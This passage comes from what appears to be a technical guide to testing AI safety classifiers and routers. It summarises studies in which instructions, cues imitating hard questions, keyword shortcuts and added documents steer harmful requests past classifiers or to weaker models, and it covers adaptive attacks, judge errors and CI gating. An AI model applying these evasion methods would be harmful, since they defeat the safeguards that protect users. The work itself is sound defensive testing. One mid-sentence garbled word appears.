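A safety router should ignore a request for a particular route, since anyone can make one. (A cost router may follow it, as OpenAI intended for GPT-5.) Surrounding text shouldn't change the route either, unless it contains something the policy covers. Cues of style or topic are harder to judge because they can also indicate a purpose, such as revising for an exam, and a policy may treat some purposes differently. Before the test, someone has to decide whether the policy gives any weight to a purpose that the service can't verify.

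### Asking for the strong model

Shafran and colleagues tested the four open cost routers from their gadget experiment by putting an explicit instruction before each question, telling the router to treat it as complex. They wrote two versions themselves and had Gemini and GPT-4o write one each. The table shows the range across the four versions. Each cell gives the upgrade rate first, then the downgrade rate, which is the share of the strong model's requests that moved to the weak one.

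| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 100% / 0% | 28–54% / 0% | 4–6% / 46–77% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0% / 31–60% | 0% / 51–66% | 0% / 100% |
| BERT classifier | 33–100% / 0–8% | 0–100% / 0–66% | 0–98% / 0–95% |
| LLM | 19–55% / 0–7% | 0–26% / 21–42% | 2–9% / 9–43% |

Averaged over the twelve combinations, the instructions moved 26% of the weak model's requests to the strong model. On the same benchmarks, random strings moved 45% and searched gadgets moved 94%. On the matrix factorisation router, the instructions moved no requests to the strong model, and every maths question that would have gone to the strong model went to the weak one instead.

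Shafran and colleagues conclude that such instructions work poorly, which is a fair summary of the average result. But on the BERT classifier, Gemini's version moved 98% to 100% of the weak model's requests to the strong model. On maths questions with the same router, GPT-4o's version moved none of the weak model's requests to the strong model and 95% of the strong model's requests to the weak one. As with gadgets, a tester should report each wording separately.

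Developers trained these routers to score questions, not to follow instructions. A BERT classifier probably scores an instruction like any other text, which would explain why two instructions with the same meaning can push the score in opposite directions.

Upgrades and downgrades can also cancel out. The LLM router had been sending about half of the multiple-choice questions to each model. Gemini's version moved 21% of the weaker model's questions up and 21% of the stronger model's questions down. About a fifth of the questions switched models, but the overall split hardly changed, so a tester who compared only the split before and after would have missed the switches.

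### Cues drawn from hard questions

Zhang and colleagues had more success with readable text on the same four routers. They used a method from Lin and colleagues that collects questions that routers rate as hard. GPT-4o then summarises what those questions have in common and writes cues with the same features. One cue presents a simple sum as needing professional analysis.

The table has the same columns as the earlier one for gadgets. They show three rates of switching to the model the attacker wanted, then the share of harmful answers before and after.

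| Router | Maths to strong model | Maths to weak model | Harmful prompts to weak model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 62.8% | 77.4% | 62.6% | 42.8% → 63.7% |
| Similarity | 79.4% | 17.8% | 10.2% | 45.2% → 46.7% |
| BERT classifier | 90.4% | 38.8% | 13.5% | 45.2% → 47.3% |
| LLM | 41.0% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 40.4% → 50.8% |

Both experiments used maths problems from GSM8K and set the routers to send about half of them to the strong model. Yet with the matrix factorisation router, Shafran's instructions moved none of the maths questions up to the strong model, while Zhang's cues moved 62.8%. With the similarity router, Shafran's instructions moved 4% to 6% and Zhang's cues moved 79.4%.

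Several differences could explain this. Shafran's instructions asked for a route, while Zhang's cues imitated the features of hard questions, which the routers had learned to score highly. Zhang and colleagues also used the four tested routers to pick the hard questions, although they call the attack box-free. An attacker without access to those routers would have to use others and might do worse.

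Length may have mattered too. The cues added about 250 characters to each prompt, while the gadgets added fewer than 50. Neither experiment included a neutral passage as long as the cues, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the cues' content.

Readable cues are also harder to filter out than gadgets. On the maths problems, the cues raised average perplexity only from 38.6 to 44.4, while gadgets raised it to 113.0. When Zhang and colleagues put a perplexity filter in front of the routers, the cues succeeded as often as before.

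Routers can rank differently on gadget and cue tests. On harmful prompts, the LLM router was the most resistant of the four to gadgets but the second least resistant to cues, after the matrix factorisation router. A tester who ran only the gadget test would have considered the LLM router the safest.

All four are cost routers, and there is less evidence about deployed products. Zhang and colleagues repeat a claim by Adversa AI, a security firm, that a short phrase could make GPT-5's router send a harmful request to a less secure model, but their experiments did not include GPT-5.

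### Topic as a shortcut

A cue may work because the router bases its decision on the question's topic. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) tests for this with a benchmark called DSC ("diverse, simple and categorized"). It includes coding and maths requests that a cheap, weak model should answer as well as a strong one, such as sorting three numbers or calculating 15 − 62. A cost router that estimated difficulty well would send these to the cheap model.

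They tested three of the RouteLLM routers and two commercial ones from Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for AI models. The table shows the share of requests each router sent to its strong model.

| Router | Simple coding | Simple maths | Writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 98% | 45% | 8% |
| LLM | 92% | 100% | 55% | 48% |
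| Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 70% | 75% | 69% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 64% | 70% | 10% |

The open routers sent nearly all the simple coding and maths to the strong model, but only 75% to 80% of the coding questions in MT-Bench, which are generally harder. Difficulty can't explain that pattern, so the routers may have been using topic as a shortcut. The Bedrock routers relied on this shortcut less for code, though they still sent most of the simple maths to the strong model. The Bedrock routers chose between models from 2024, so their current versions may behave differently.

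Kassem and colleagues used default thresholds for every topic, which probably exaggerated the open routers' results. When Shafran and colleagues set thresholds using general chat questions, about 98% of multiple-choice and maths questions went to the strong model, so they set new thresholds for each benchmark. Kassem and colleagues also tried other thresholds and could cut the strong model's share of MT-Bench maths from 100% to 0%, but this also sent role-play and other requests to the weak model. Changing the threshold affects how many requests go to each model, but it doesn't make the router better at distinguishing easy maths questions from hard ones.

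They then tested the shortcut directly by adding maths or coding keywords to writing, science and role-play requests that had gone to the weak model. On average, 98% of the requests switched to the strong model. The paper reports no control with unrelated keywords, so some of the effect may come from adding any words at all.

The shortcut had the opposite effect on harmful requests. The matrix factorisation and BERT routers sent over 90% of the 50 harmful requests to the weak model. In a separate test with Mistral 7B as the weak model and GPT-4o as the strong one, Mistral complied with all the harmful requests, while GPT-4o complied with none in their plain form. These routers therefore tended to choose the model that would comply, even without any manipulation.

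Kassem and colleagues suspect that the training data led the router to send harmful requests to the weak model. Of 48 harmful requests that went to that model, 45 closely resembled examples in the data, and they describe this as a possible backdoor. A more ordinary explanation is that the people who compared the models' answers preferred an answer to a refusal, so the router learned to favor the weak model for such requests.

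A safety classifier that had learned a similar shortcut, such as sending requests with words like "toxin" to the fallback, might also miss a harmful request presented as fiction or bookkeeping. Testers can check for this by adding vocabulary from a flagged field to harmless requests and vocabulary from an unflagged field to harmful ones.

### Documents around an unchanged request

Many services search for relevant documents and put them in the prompt next to the user's request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If a classifier checks the whole prompt, the documents can affect its decision. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in five models: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which were prompted to act as classifiers.

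The researchers took 6,795 harmful requests from seven public collections and added the five most relevant Wikipedia passages to each. Each classifier judged the requests with and without the passages. The researchers also collected 54,179 answers to the requests from eight language models, and the classifiers judged each answer once with the passages visible and once with them hidden. They repeated the tests with 1,569 harmless requests from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard.

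| Text judged | Average flip rate | Flips that introduced an error |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10.9% | 72% |
| Answers to harmful requests | 8.4% | 64% of 150 checked by hand |
| Harmless requests | about 14% | 33% |

The averages conceal large differences between classifiers. On harmful requests, flip rates ranged from about 3% to 24%. Llama Guard 4 had the highest, and about 90% of its flips introduced an error. The resulting rise in missed detections is

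> flip rate × (share introducing an error − share correcting one) = 24% × (0.90 − 0.10) ≈ 19 percentage points

The average rise across all five was 7.3 points. A classifier that is stable on requests may still be unstable on answers. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable of the five on requests but the least stable on answers, where about 15% of its decisions flipped. A provider that uses one model for both checks should test it separately on requests and answers.

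On harmless requests, most flips corrected a false alarm. The Wikipedia passages seem to have pushed the classifiers towards "safe" on both harmful and harmless requests, which reduced false alarms but increased missed detections, much as raising the threshold would. She and colleagues suggest that the classifiers associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or default to "safe" when a prompt becomes more complicated. If they had tested only harmless requests, adding the passages would have seemed to make the classifiers more accurate.

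A single passage was enough to cause many of the flips, and adding more raised the rate only slightly. Randomly chosen passages also caused flips. On harmful requests, they caused fewer flips than relevant passages did for three classifiers and more for the other two, including Llama Guard 4. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from any extra text in the prompt. A different search method lowered the flip rates, but many flips remained.

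Two simple remedies helped only a little. Having GPT-oss-120B reason for longer cut its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers. Telling the classifiers to ignore any documents reduced flips in most cases, but for four of the five, a larger share of the flips on harmful requests went from a correct classification to a wrong one.

These results apply directly to services whose classifiers check search results and files, as Anthropic's do. The researchers assumed that Wikipedia passages are harmless and don't change the correct decision. A tester who uses a company's own documents should check whether the same is true of them, because a file may contain material that the policy requires the classifier to flag.

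### Building a steering test

For each cue, the tester writes a neutral sentence of the same length and tone, then adds the two to separate copies of the seed, in the same position, so that the versions differ only in the cue. If the cue introduces the captopril question as revision for a pharmacology exam, the neutral sentence could mention a geography exam. If only the pharmacology version changes the route, the subject is probably responsible. If both versions change it, the cause may be the mention of an exam or just the extra sentence. A second neutral sentence of the same length, about the weather, would help distinguish these.

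A neutral sentence can itself act as a cue, and wordings with the same meaning can have opposite effects, as Shafran's instructions did. The tester should therefore write several versions of each cue and its neutral partner, and finalize them before seeing any scores. If anyone used the classifier's scores to write or select the cues, the tester should disclose this in the test report.

Harmful seeds show whether a cue gets requests past the classifier, and harmless seeds show whether it causes over-blocking. In the running example, ten cues and ten neutral partners on 100 harmful and 100 harmless seeds make 4,000 requests, plus the 200 seeds themselves. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

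| Text added | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests diverted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 100 (10%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Neutral sentence | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |
| Steering cue | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

Compared with the seeds alone, adding the cues raised missed detections by 14 percentage points. Adding neutral sentences raised them by 3 points, so the content of the cues explains the other 11. The cues also more than halved false alarms, so ordinary users would have less to complain about, and anyone who looked only at complaints would miss the problem. A cue that raised harm scores would have the opposite effect, with more harmless requests diverted and fewer harmful ones missed.

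To test the effect of surrounding text, the tester can send each request alone, with relevant documents, and with random documents of the same total length. The request must stay word for word the same and fit within the text that the classifier can process. She et al. left Llama Guard 2 out of their tests with eight or more passages because most of those prompts were too long for it. If a service silently cuts off long prompts, the classifier may never receive the harmful request, and the tester could mistake that for a steering failure. The tester can tell the two apart by logging the exact text that the classifier receives.

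## How far a pass rate can be trusted

Suppose the provider in the running example improves its classifier, which then catches all 1,000 paraphrases of the 100 harmful seeds. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because those paraphrases are only a sample of the ones people could write. If the true rate were p and the tests were independent, a clean run would have a probability of (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

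> (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%

If a classifier passes every test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. This assumes the tests are independent, which ten paraphrases of one request are not. If the classifier recognises a request in one wording, it will probably recognise it in the next, so later paraphrases add less information.

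### Counting seeds instead of paraphrases

A standard correction from survey statistics gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative:

> effective tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of paraphrases, m is the number per seed, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two paraphrases of the same seed. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if paraphrases of a seed always pass or fail together. The same clean run supports quite different bounds depending on ρ:

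| Assumption | Effective tests | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All tests independent | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| ρ = 0.28 | 283 | 1.1% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 182 | 1.6% |
| Count only the seeds | 100 | 3.0% |

The tester can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because every result is the same, so the value has to come from an earlier run or a similar dataset. Counting seeds instead of paraphrases avoids the need for ρ. If 100 seeds with ten paraphrases each produce no failures, then at most about 3% of such requests would have a failing paraphrase among ten, and the failure rate per paraphrase can't be higher than that.

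The value of 0.28 comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which measured the effect of grouping on a maths test called MGSM. The test has 250 questions, each in ten languages, much like ten paraphrases of each seed. The standard error, which measures how much a result would vary between samples, was 0.86 percentage points when Miller treated all 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 when he allowed for the grouping. That ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05.

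When a run does contain failures, the tester can calculate the clustered standard error directly from the log, using Miller's formula:

> clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, s is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and s̄ is the average of s. The sum covers every ordered pair of different paraphrases that share a seed. If paraphrases of a seed tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

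Before the improvement, the classifier missed 12.6% of the harmful paraphrases, and 88 of the 126 misses came from ten seeds. This implies a correlation of at least about 0.55 between paraphrases of the same seed. The ordinary 95% interval is 10.5% to 14.7%, but an interval that accounts for this clustering is at least as wide as 7.6% to 17.6%.

Adding paraphrases of the same seeds can expose new failures but hardly narrows such an interval. With a correlation of 0.5, going from ten to twenty paraphrases per seed raises the effective number of tests from 182 to 190, whereas doubling the number of seeds raises it to 364.

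### Comparing two versions

Suppose the old classifier missed 12.6% of the paraphrases and a new version misses 9.6%. If each miss rate is given its own clustered interval, the uncertainty in the difference is about 7 points either way, so the 3-point improvement could easily be chance. But both versions received the same texts, and a seed that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question, which removes most of the variation due to the choice of questions.

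To do this, the tester counts the paraphrases of each seed that each version misses and takes the difference. Suppose the new version misses two fewer for 20 seeds, two more for 5 seeds, and the same number for the other 75. The average improvement is still 3 points, but its 95% interval now runs from about 1 to 5 points. The new version is probably better on this kind of test, although the five seeds that got worse are worth checking. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing and averaging over repeated answers can together detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

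Kaplan (2026) applied the same ideas to changes in a model's behaviour after further training, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He wrote six paraphrases of each question and treated the question as the independent unit, so 180 prompts counted as 30 independent units. He also compared two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. When he found no change, he calculated how large a change the test could have missed. A provider that claims a new classifier is "no worse" should do the same, since a small test will often miss a real difference.

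Pairing doesn't help if the two results measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare this to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival. They argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are valid. One version's success rate over a single try therefore can't be compared with another's over fifty tries.

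Reusing old gadgets causes a less obvious version of this problem. If the tester found them by searching against the old classifier, sending them to the new one only shows whether they transfer. The new classifier will probably look stronger even if a fresh search would beat it just as easily.

### What changes when someone keeps trying

A failure rate of 0.3% per try sounds low, but an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would succeed at least once with a probability of

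> 1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the失败 rate were at the 0.3% bound, 1,000 tests would probably have turned up a failure, so an attacker with 1,000 tries would probably find one too. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 independent tries has at most a 5% chance of success, the tester would need about 58,000 independent tests without a failure.

Real attempts differ from this model. If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, resending that text achieves nothing. An attacker who sees which wordings came close can improve on them, so later attempts may be better than earlier ones. But the provider may also notice the attempts and add checks to the account.

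Some requests are also much easier to get through than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, gave each request its own chance of success per try. They assumed that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The share of requests that succeed at least once in N tries is then, for large N, about

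> 1 − c / N^α

where c depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests are nearly immune, so extra tries help more slowly. Three sets of requests can share an average of 0.3% per try and still carry very different risks:

| Chance of success per try | Requests that succeed within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.3% for every request | 95% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.4 and β = 133 | 58% |
| 100% for 3 requests in 1,000, zero for the rest | 0.3% |

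The ranking of two attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth. The researchers used 100 tries per request to predict success rates at 1,000 tries, with an average error of under 2 points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They assumed that tries at the same request are independent, so their model doesn't describe an attacker who learns from each response.

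Whether one success is enough depends on the attacker's goal. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes succeeding at least once in several tries from succeeding every time. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 3% chance of succeeding all five times. Someone who wants one dangerous answer needs only one success, while succeeding every time matters more to someone who wants to sell a tool that buyers can rely on.

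### Risk and the effort behind it

The number of tries is a crude measure of effort, because one try can use far more computing than another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured effort by the computing an attack used. They tested ten open language models with up to ten queries per harmful request. After each query, they recorded the share of requests that had succeeded so far and the average computing used. This gives a curve of risk against computing, which they summarise by the computing needed to reach 50% risk.

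The study tested three kinds of attack. One used a model's internal gradients to search for an attack string, one had another model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and one applied ready-made templates. Each cell in the table gives the computation needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations, followed by the share of HarmBench requests that succeeded within ten queries.

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
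|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 / 99% | 15.5 / 99% | 8.2 / 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 / 73% | 38.9 / 97% | 22.8 / 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached / 36% | 31.3 / 98% | 21.2 / 86% |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 / 67% | 44.8 / 75% | 24.5 / 83% |

The three attacks on the smallest model had similar success rates, but gradient search took more than twice as much effort as the templates. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training. Rewriting took more effort and succeeded less often against SafeRL, but gradient search succeeded on 67% of requests, up from 36%. A tester who tried only rewriting would have reported a clear improvement. The effort needed to reach 50% risk with templates also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, which is another reason to report categories separately.

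Gradient search cost 20 times as much on the 7B model as on the 0.5B model. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters and costs correspondingly more to run, which probably explains most of the increase better than greater resistance does. Someone attacking a commercial service also doesn't pay for the provider's computing in this way.

For a safety router, the tester could plot the share of harmful seeds that reach the strong model against the number of requests, the number of accounts or the money spent. The 50% mark would be far too high for most safety purposes, and the researchers note that others can choose a different one. Gadgets also need separate accounting, because an attacker needs to run the search only once and can reuse the result. Shafran and colleagues' slowest search took about 31 minutes, or less than two seconds per request if the gadget works on 1,000 requests.

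### Attackers who adapt

All the bounds so far apply to new rewordings that resemble those in the test. If a language model wrote the paraphrases, the bounds cover paraphrases that model would write for similar requests under the same instructions. An attacker isn't limited to such rewordings and will look for the ones the classifier handles worst. A failure that affects one paraphrase in a million will hardly ever appear in a fixed test suite, but a search guided by the classifier's scores might find it in a few thousand steps.

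A provider can also tune a classifier until it passes a fixed suite without making it much harder to fool. The perplexity filter described earlier looked nearly perfect until Shafran and colleagues changed their search to evade it. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a larger 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, in which attacks tailored to each of 12 recent defences succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported failure rates near zero. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that a staged attack on one system with several layers of safeguards succeeded on 71% of clearly harmful requests, while an ordinary persuasion-based attack succeeded on 0%.

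A search for rewordings that finds no failures is stronger evidence of robustness than a perfect score on a fixed test suite, but only against attackers with similar methods, access and budgets. The test report should therefore state the search's method, access and budget.

### When the judge is wrong

A tester can read a request's route from the log. Finding out whether a misrouted request got a harmful answer usually requires a judge, which is a model that labels answers as harmful or harmless. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers that people had labelled. They then had a model rewrite the answers as stories, and separately placed harmless text before and after each original answer. Each cell below gives the share of harmful answers the judge missed, then the share of harmless answers it labelled harmful.

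| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten as stories | Harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 12% / 6% | 100% / 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% / 12% | 2% / 18% | 28% / 4% |
| HarmBench | 12% / 22% | 36% / 14% | 12% / 16% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% / 10% | 70% / 4% | 90% / 2% |

People who labelled the stories without seeing the original labels gave the same labels every time, so the rewriting hadn't removed the harm. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original answers, but it missed every harmful answer when the researchers put harmless text around the answers. HarmBench's judge withstood that change but missed 94% of harmful answers when the researchers added a much longer passage at the end.

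With 50 harmful answers, each one changes the miss rate by 2 percentage points. WildGuard missed one, or 2%, but its true miss rate could be as high as 9%. The jump to 100% is far too large to be chance. A steering test that presents requests as fiction will tend to get stories as answers, and three of these judges missed more harm in stories.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a simple formula for the effect of such errors on a measured failure rate:

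> measured rate = F + (T − F) × true rate

T is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and F is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Suppose 8% of answers are really harmful. On the original answers, HarmBench's judge has a T of 88% and an F of 22%, so it would report a failure rate of 22% + (88% − 22%) × 8%, or about 27%. If the same answers were written as stories, it would report 18%, a drop of a third, even though the system was no safer. If the answers were surrounded by harmless text, WildGuard would report zero.

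When real failures are rare, most of the measured rate comes from false alarms. The tester can estimate the true rate by solving the formula for it, but needs T and F for the kind of answers in the test, so people have to label a sample. If F is 12% in a sample of 50 harmless answers, its standard error is 4.6 points. For WildGuard, that error alone makes the corrected rate uncertain by about 10 points either way, at 95% confidence. Having the judge label another 10,000 answers wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. Feng and colleagues therefore include it when they test whether a failure rate is below a set limit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many from a judge.

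The more times an attack is tried, the more likely a false alarm is to be counted as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless answers and the tester stops at the first flagged answer, there is a 95% chance of a false "success" within 1,000 tries, even if every answer is harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that this particularly inflated the results of attacks that make many tries. On answers from attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, one judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 at telling harmful answers from harmless ones, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing. People had labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals, so the judges would probably do better on a full set of answers. But the successes a tester reports are also flagged answers, so a person should check them.

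The judge's instructions also affect the measured rate. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge twelve sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. The measured share of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Nobody had labelled the answers by hand, so the experiment doesn't show which instructions were best. Most of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, where the rate moved by up to 39.6 points. It moved by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime, so a test confined to those fields may be less sensitive to the judge's instructions. Even so, both versions in a comparison need the same judge and the same instructions.

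### What each result supports

| Result | What the tester can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A failure found, and confirmed by a person | This version breaks the requirement on this text | How common such failures are |
| A pass on a fixed suite | Failures are rare for similar requests and rewordings; with 100 seeds, at most about 3% of requests | Whether someone searching for a failure would find one |
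| A pass under search | This search, with this access and budget, found no way through | Other methods, better access and larger budgets |
| An improvement between versions, on the same tests and with the same judge | The new version fails less often on these tests, if the paired interval excludes zero | Whether it also resists attacks made for the new version |

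## Running the suite in continuous integration

Continuous integration (CI) means running automated tests on every change to a system before accepting the change. A gate is a CI rule that blocks a change when the results fall below a set standard. To test a safety classifier in CI, a team must decide which changes start a run, how many tests to run each time, and which results block a change.

### Which changes should start a run

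Changes to the classifier weights, tokeniser, threshold or fallback model all need testing. A new tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, can change a request's score even when its words stay the same. Moving the threshold changes decisions without changing any scores. A new fallback model doesn't change decisions, but it changes what diverted users receive and may answer harmful requests that the old one refused.

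If the classifier is itself a language model, even small edits to its prompt or written policy also need testing. *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8* reports that on 16 April 2026, Anthropic changed an instruction in Claude Code's system prompt to make answers shorter. The change made the tool worse at coding, and Anthropic reverted it four days later and promised larger internal tests before wide releases. Anthropic had also lowered the tool's default reasoning effort in March and restored it in April after users complained. Neither change involved a safety classifier, but similar changes could have similar side effects on a classifier that runs on a prompt and a reasoning setting.

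Customers can make such edits too. Codex can have a second AI agent approve or deny any action that would take the coding agent outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, companies and individual users can replace parts of this reviewer's policy with their own text. A company that does so has a reviewer that OpenAI never tested, so it needs its own suite.

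Configuration can also keep a safeguard from running. According to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, Codex applies stricter approval settings when a user selects a model specialised in computer security. An early version of this rule depended on another setting, so some centrally managed installations could skip it. OpenAI fixed this in release 0.146.1 in August 2026. Tests that send text straight to a classifier can't find this kind of fault, so the suite needs at least one test for each supported configuration to check whether the request reaches the classifier.

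When a vendor updates a hosted classifier, the team using it may see no change in its own code. Release notes help, but the relevant line is easy to miss. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the notes for Codex 0.170.0, released on 18 November. Three of the 48 listed changes affect how Codex selects the reviewer, how much room the reviewer keeps for command output, and how it reuses its history, but none of them appears in the highlights at the top. Vendors can also update a hosted model without publishing anything, so the team should run the same tests against the live service on a schedule.

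### Three sizes of run

The costs below are for the running example and use assumed prices. A call to the classifier alone takes half a second and costs $0.001, with ten calls running at once. A request through the whole service, including the answer and a judge, takes ten seconds and costs $0.02, with twenty running at once.

| When | What runs | Requests | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 40 seeds with four paraphrases each, classifier only | 200 | 10 seconds | $0.20 |
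| Every night | All frozen paraphrase, gadget and steering tests, whole service | 7,100 | 1 hour | $142 |
| Before a release | The nightly tests, 2,000 fresh paraphrases and a new gadget search | 169,100 | 3.5 hours, plus human review | $342 |

If developers make 30 changes a day, the small set costs $6 a day. Running the nightly set on every change would cost $4,260 a day and delay each change by an hour.

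The 40 seeds should cover every category in the policy and include requests that an earlier version of the classifier got wrong, as well as some that score close to the threshold. A set chosen this way is good at detecting changes but can't be used to estimate how often the classifier fails in general.

Most of the requests before a release come from the gadget search. Ten searches of up to 3,200 candidates, each scored on five seeds, make up to 160,000 calls to the classifier. The old gadgets in the nightly run can't replace this search, because they only test transfer. The release run also needs fresh paraphrases, because developers may have unintentionally tuned the classifier to the frozen ones. The new paraphrases need the same meaning checks as the original set. Reading 200 of them at a minute each would take a person over three hours.

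### Random failures and the gate

The simplest gate requires every test to pass. Suppose the suite has 2,000 tests and each has a 0.1% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the change, such as random variation in a classifier that is itself a language model. The chance that a sound change passes all of them is

> 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%

The gate would therefore block about 86% of good changes. Even with the small set of 200, it would block 18%. Developers would soon start rerunning the suite until it passed, or ignoring it.

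The table compares this gate with three others. The last column is for a change with a real fault that lets one harmful request through half the time.

| Rule | Sound changes blocked | Faulty changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Every test must pass | 86% | 93% |
| Allow up to five failures | 1.7% | 3% |
| Rerun each failure once, and block if it fails again | 0.2% | 25% |
| Rerun each failure 20 times, and block if it fails again at least once | 4% | 52% |

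Allowing five failures nearly eliminates false blocks but lets most small faults through. If three harmful requests started getting through every time, the gate would still pass the change about two times in three. Rerunning each failure once suits harmless requests, where an occasional false alarm does limited damage, but it suits harmful ones poorly because an attacker can also send a request twice. Rerunning each failure 20 times adds only about 40 requests on average and catches twice as many intermittent faults in harmful requests as rerunning it once. The gate still misses nearly half of these faults, because the affected request may pass its first test and never be rerun.

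These calculations assume that random failures are independent, but a service outage can make hundreds of tests fail together. The log should therefore record a timeout as a missing result, not a decision. OpenAI's Codex reports its reviewer's timeouts separately from denials and tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. The gate also needs a limit on missing results, or a run in which half the tests never finished could pass.

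An all-must-pass rule has a worse problem in the running example. The current classifier misses 126 of the 1,000 harmful paraphrases, so the gate would block every change until someone fixed all 126. Comparing each new version with the previous one avoids this. The gate counts the tests that the old version passed and the new one fails, then subtracts the tests that the old version failed and the new one passes. The team can first compare the unchanged classifier with itself, as Kaplan did, to see how much of this difference is noise.

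A gate that compares each version only with the previous one can let quality slip gradually. If it allows missed detections to rise by one percentage point per change, it could pass ten changes that together add ten points. The gate therefore also needs a fixed ceiling on the missed-detection rate.

Missed detections and false alarms need separate limits. If the gate counted all errors together, a change that removed many false alarms could pass even if it let a few more dangerous requests through.

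### A blocked change

This configuration combines the rules for the running example, assuming that the current version raises false alarms on 85 of the 1,000 harmless paraphrases.

```
when weights, tokeniser, threshold, prompt, policy,
     settings, request format or fallback model change:
         run small_set
every night:
         run full_set on live version and candidate
before release:
         run full_set, fresh_paraphrases, new_gadget_search

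a test "newly fails" if the live version passes it and
     the candidate fails it, then fails again in 20 reruns
     (harmless tests: 1 rerun)

block if any of these is true:
     missing results                      > 1% of tests
     harmful tests missed                 > 13%
     harmless tests diverted              > 10%
     newly missed minus newly caught      > 10 per 1,000
     newly diverted minus newly allowed   > 20 per 1,000
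     a request on the must-catch list newly fails
```

The ceilings are just above the current results, so the gate stops the classifier from getting worse while the team works on its existing failures. The team would lower the ceilings after each improvement.

Suppose users complain that questions like the captopril one keep going to the fallback. A developer adds a line to the classifier's prompt saying that questions about the history of medicine are harmless. The small set passes, and that night the full set gives these results:

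| | Live version | Candidate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful paraphrases missed | 126 (12.6%) | 160 (16.0%) | 13% |
| Harmless paraphrases diverted | 85 (8.5%) | 40 (4.0%) | 10% |
| All errors | 211 | 200 | none |

The candidate makes fewer total errors, and users would probably prefer it. But it misses 34 more harmful paraphrases, so the gate blocks it. In the log, the developer finds that 30 of the 34 come from four seeds, in paraphrases that mention a historical case in passing. The new line seems to make the classifier treat any mention of history as a sign that the request is harmless. Four seeds give little idea of how common such misses would be in real traffic, but the new line does let these requests through, which is reason enough to rewrite it.

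### Keeping runs comparable

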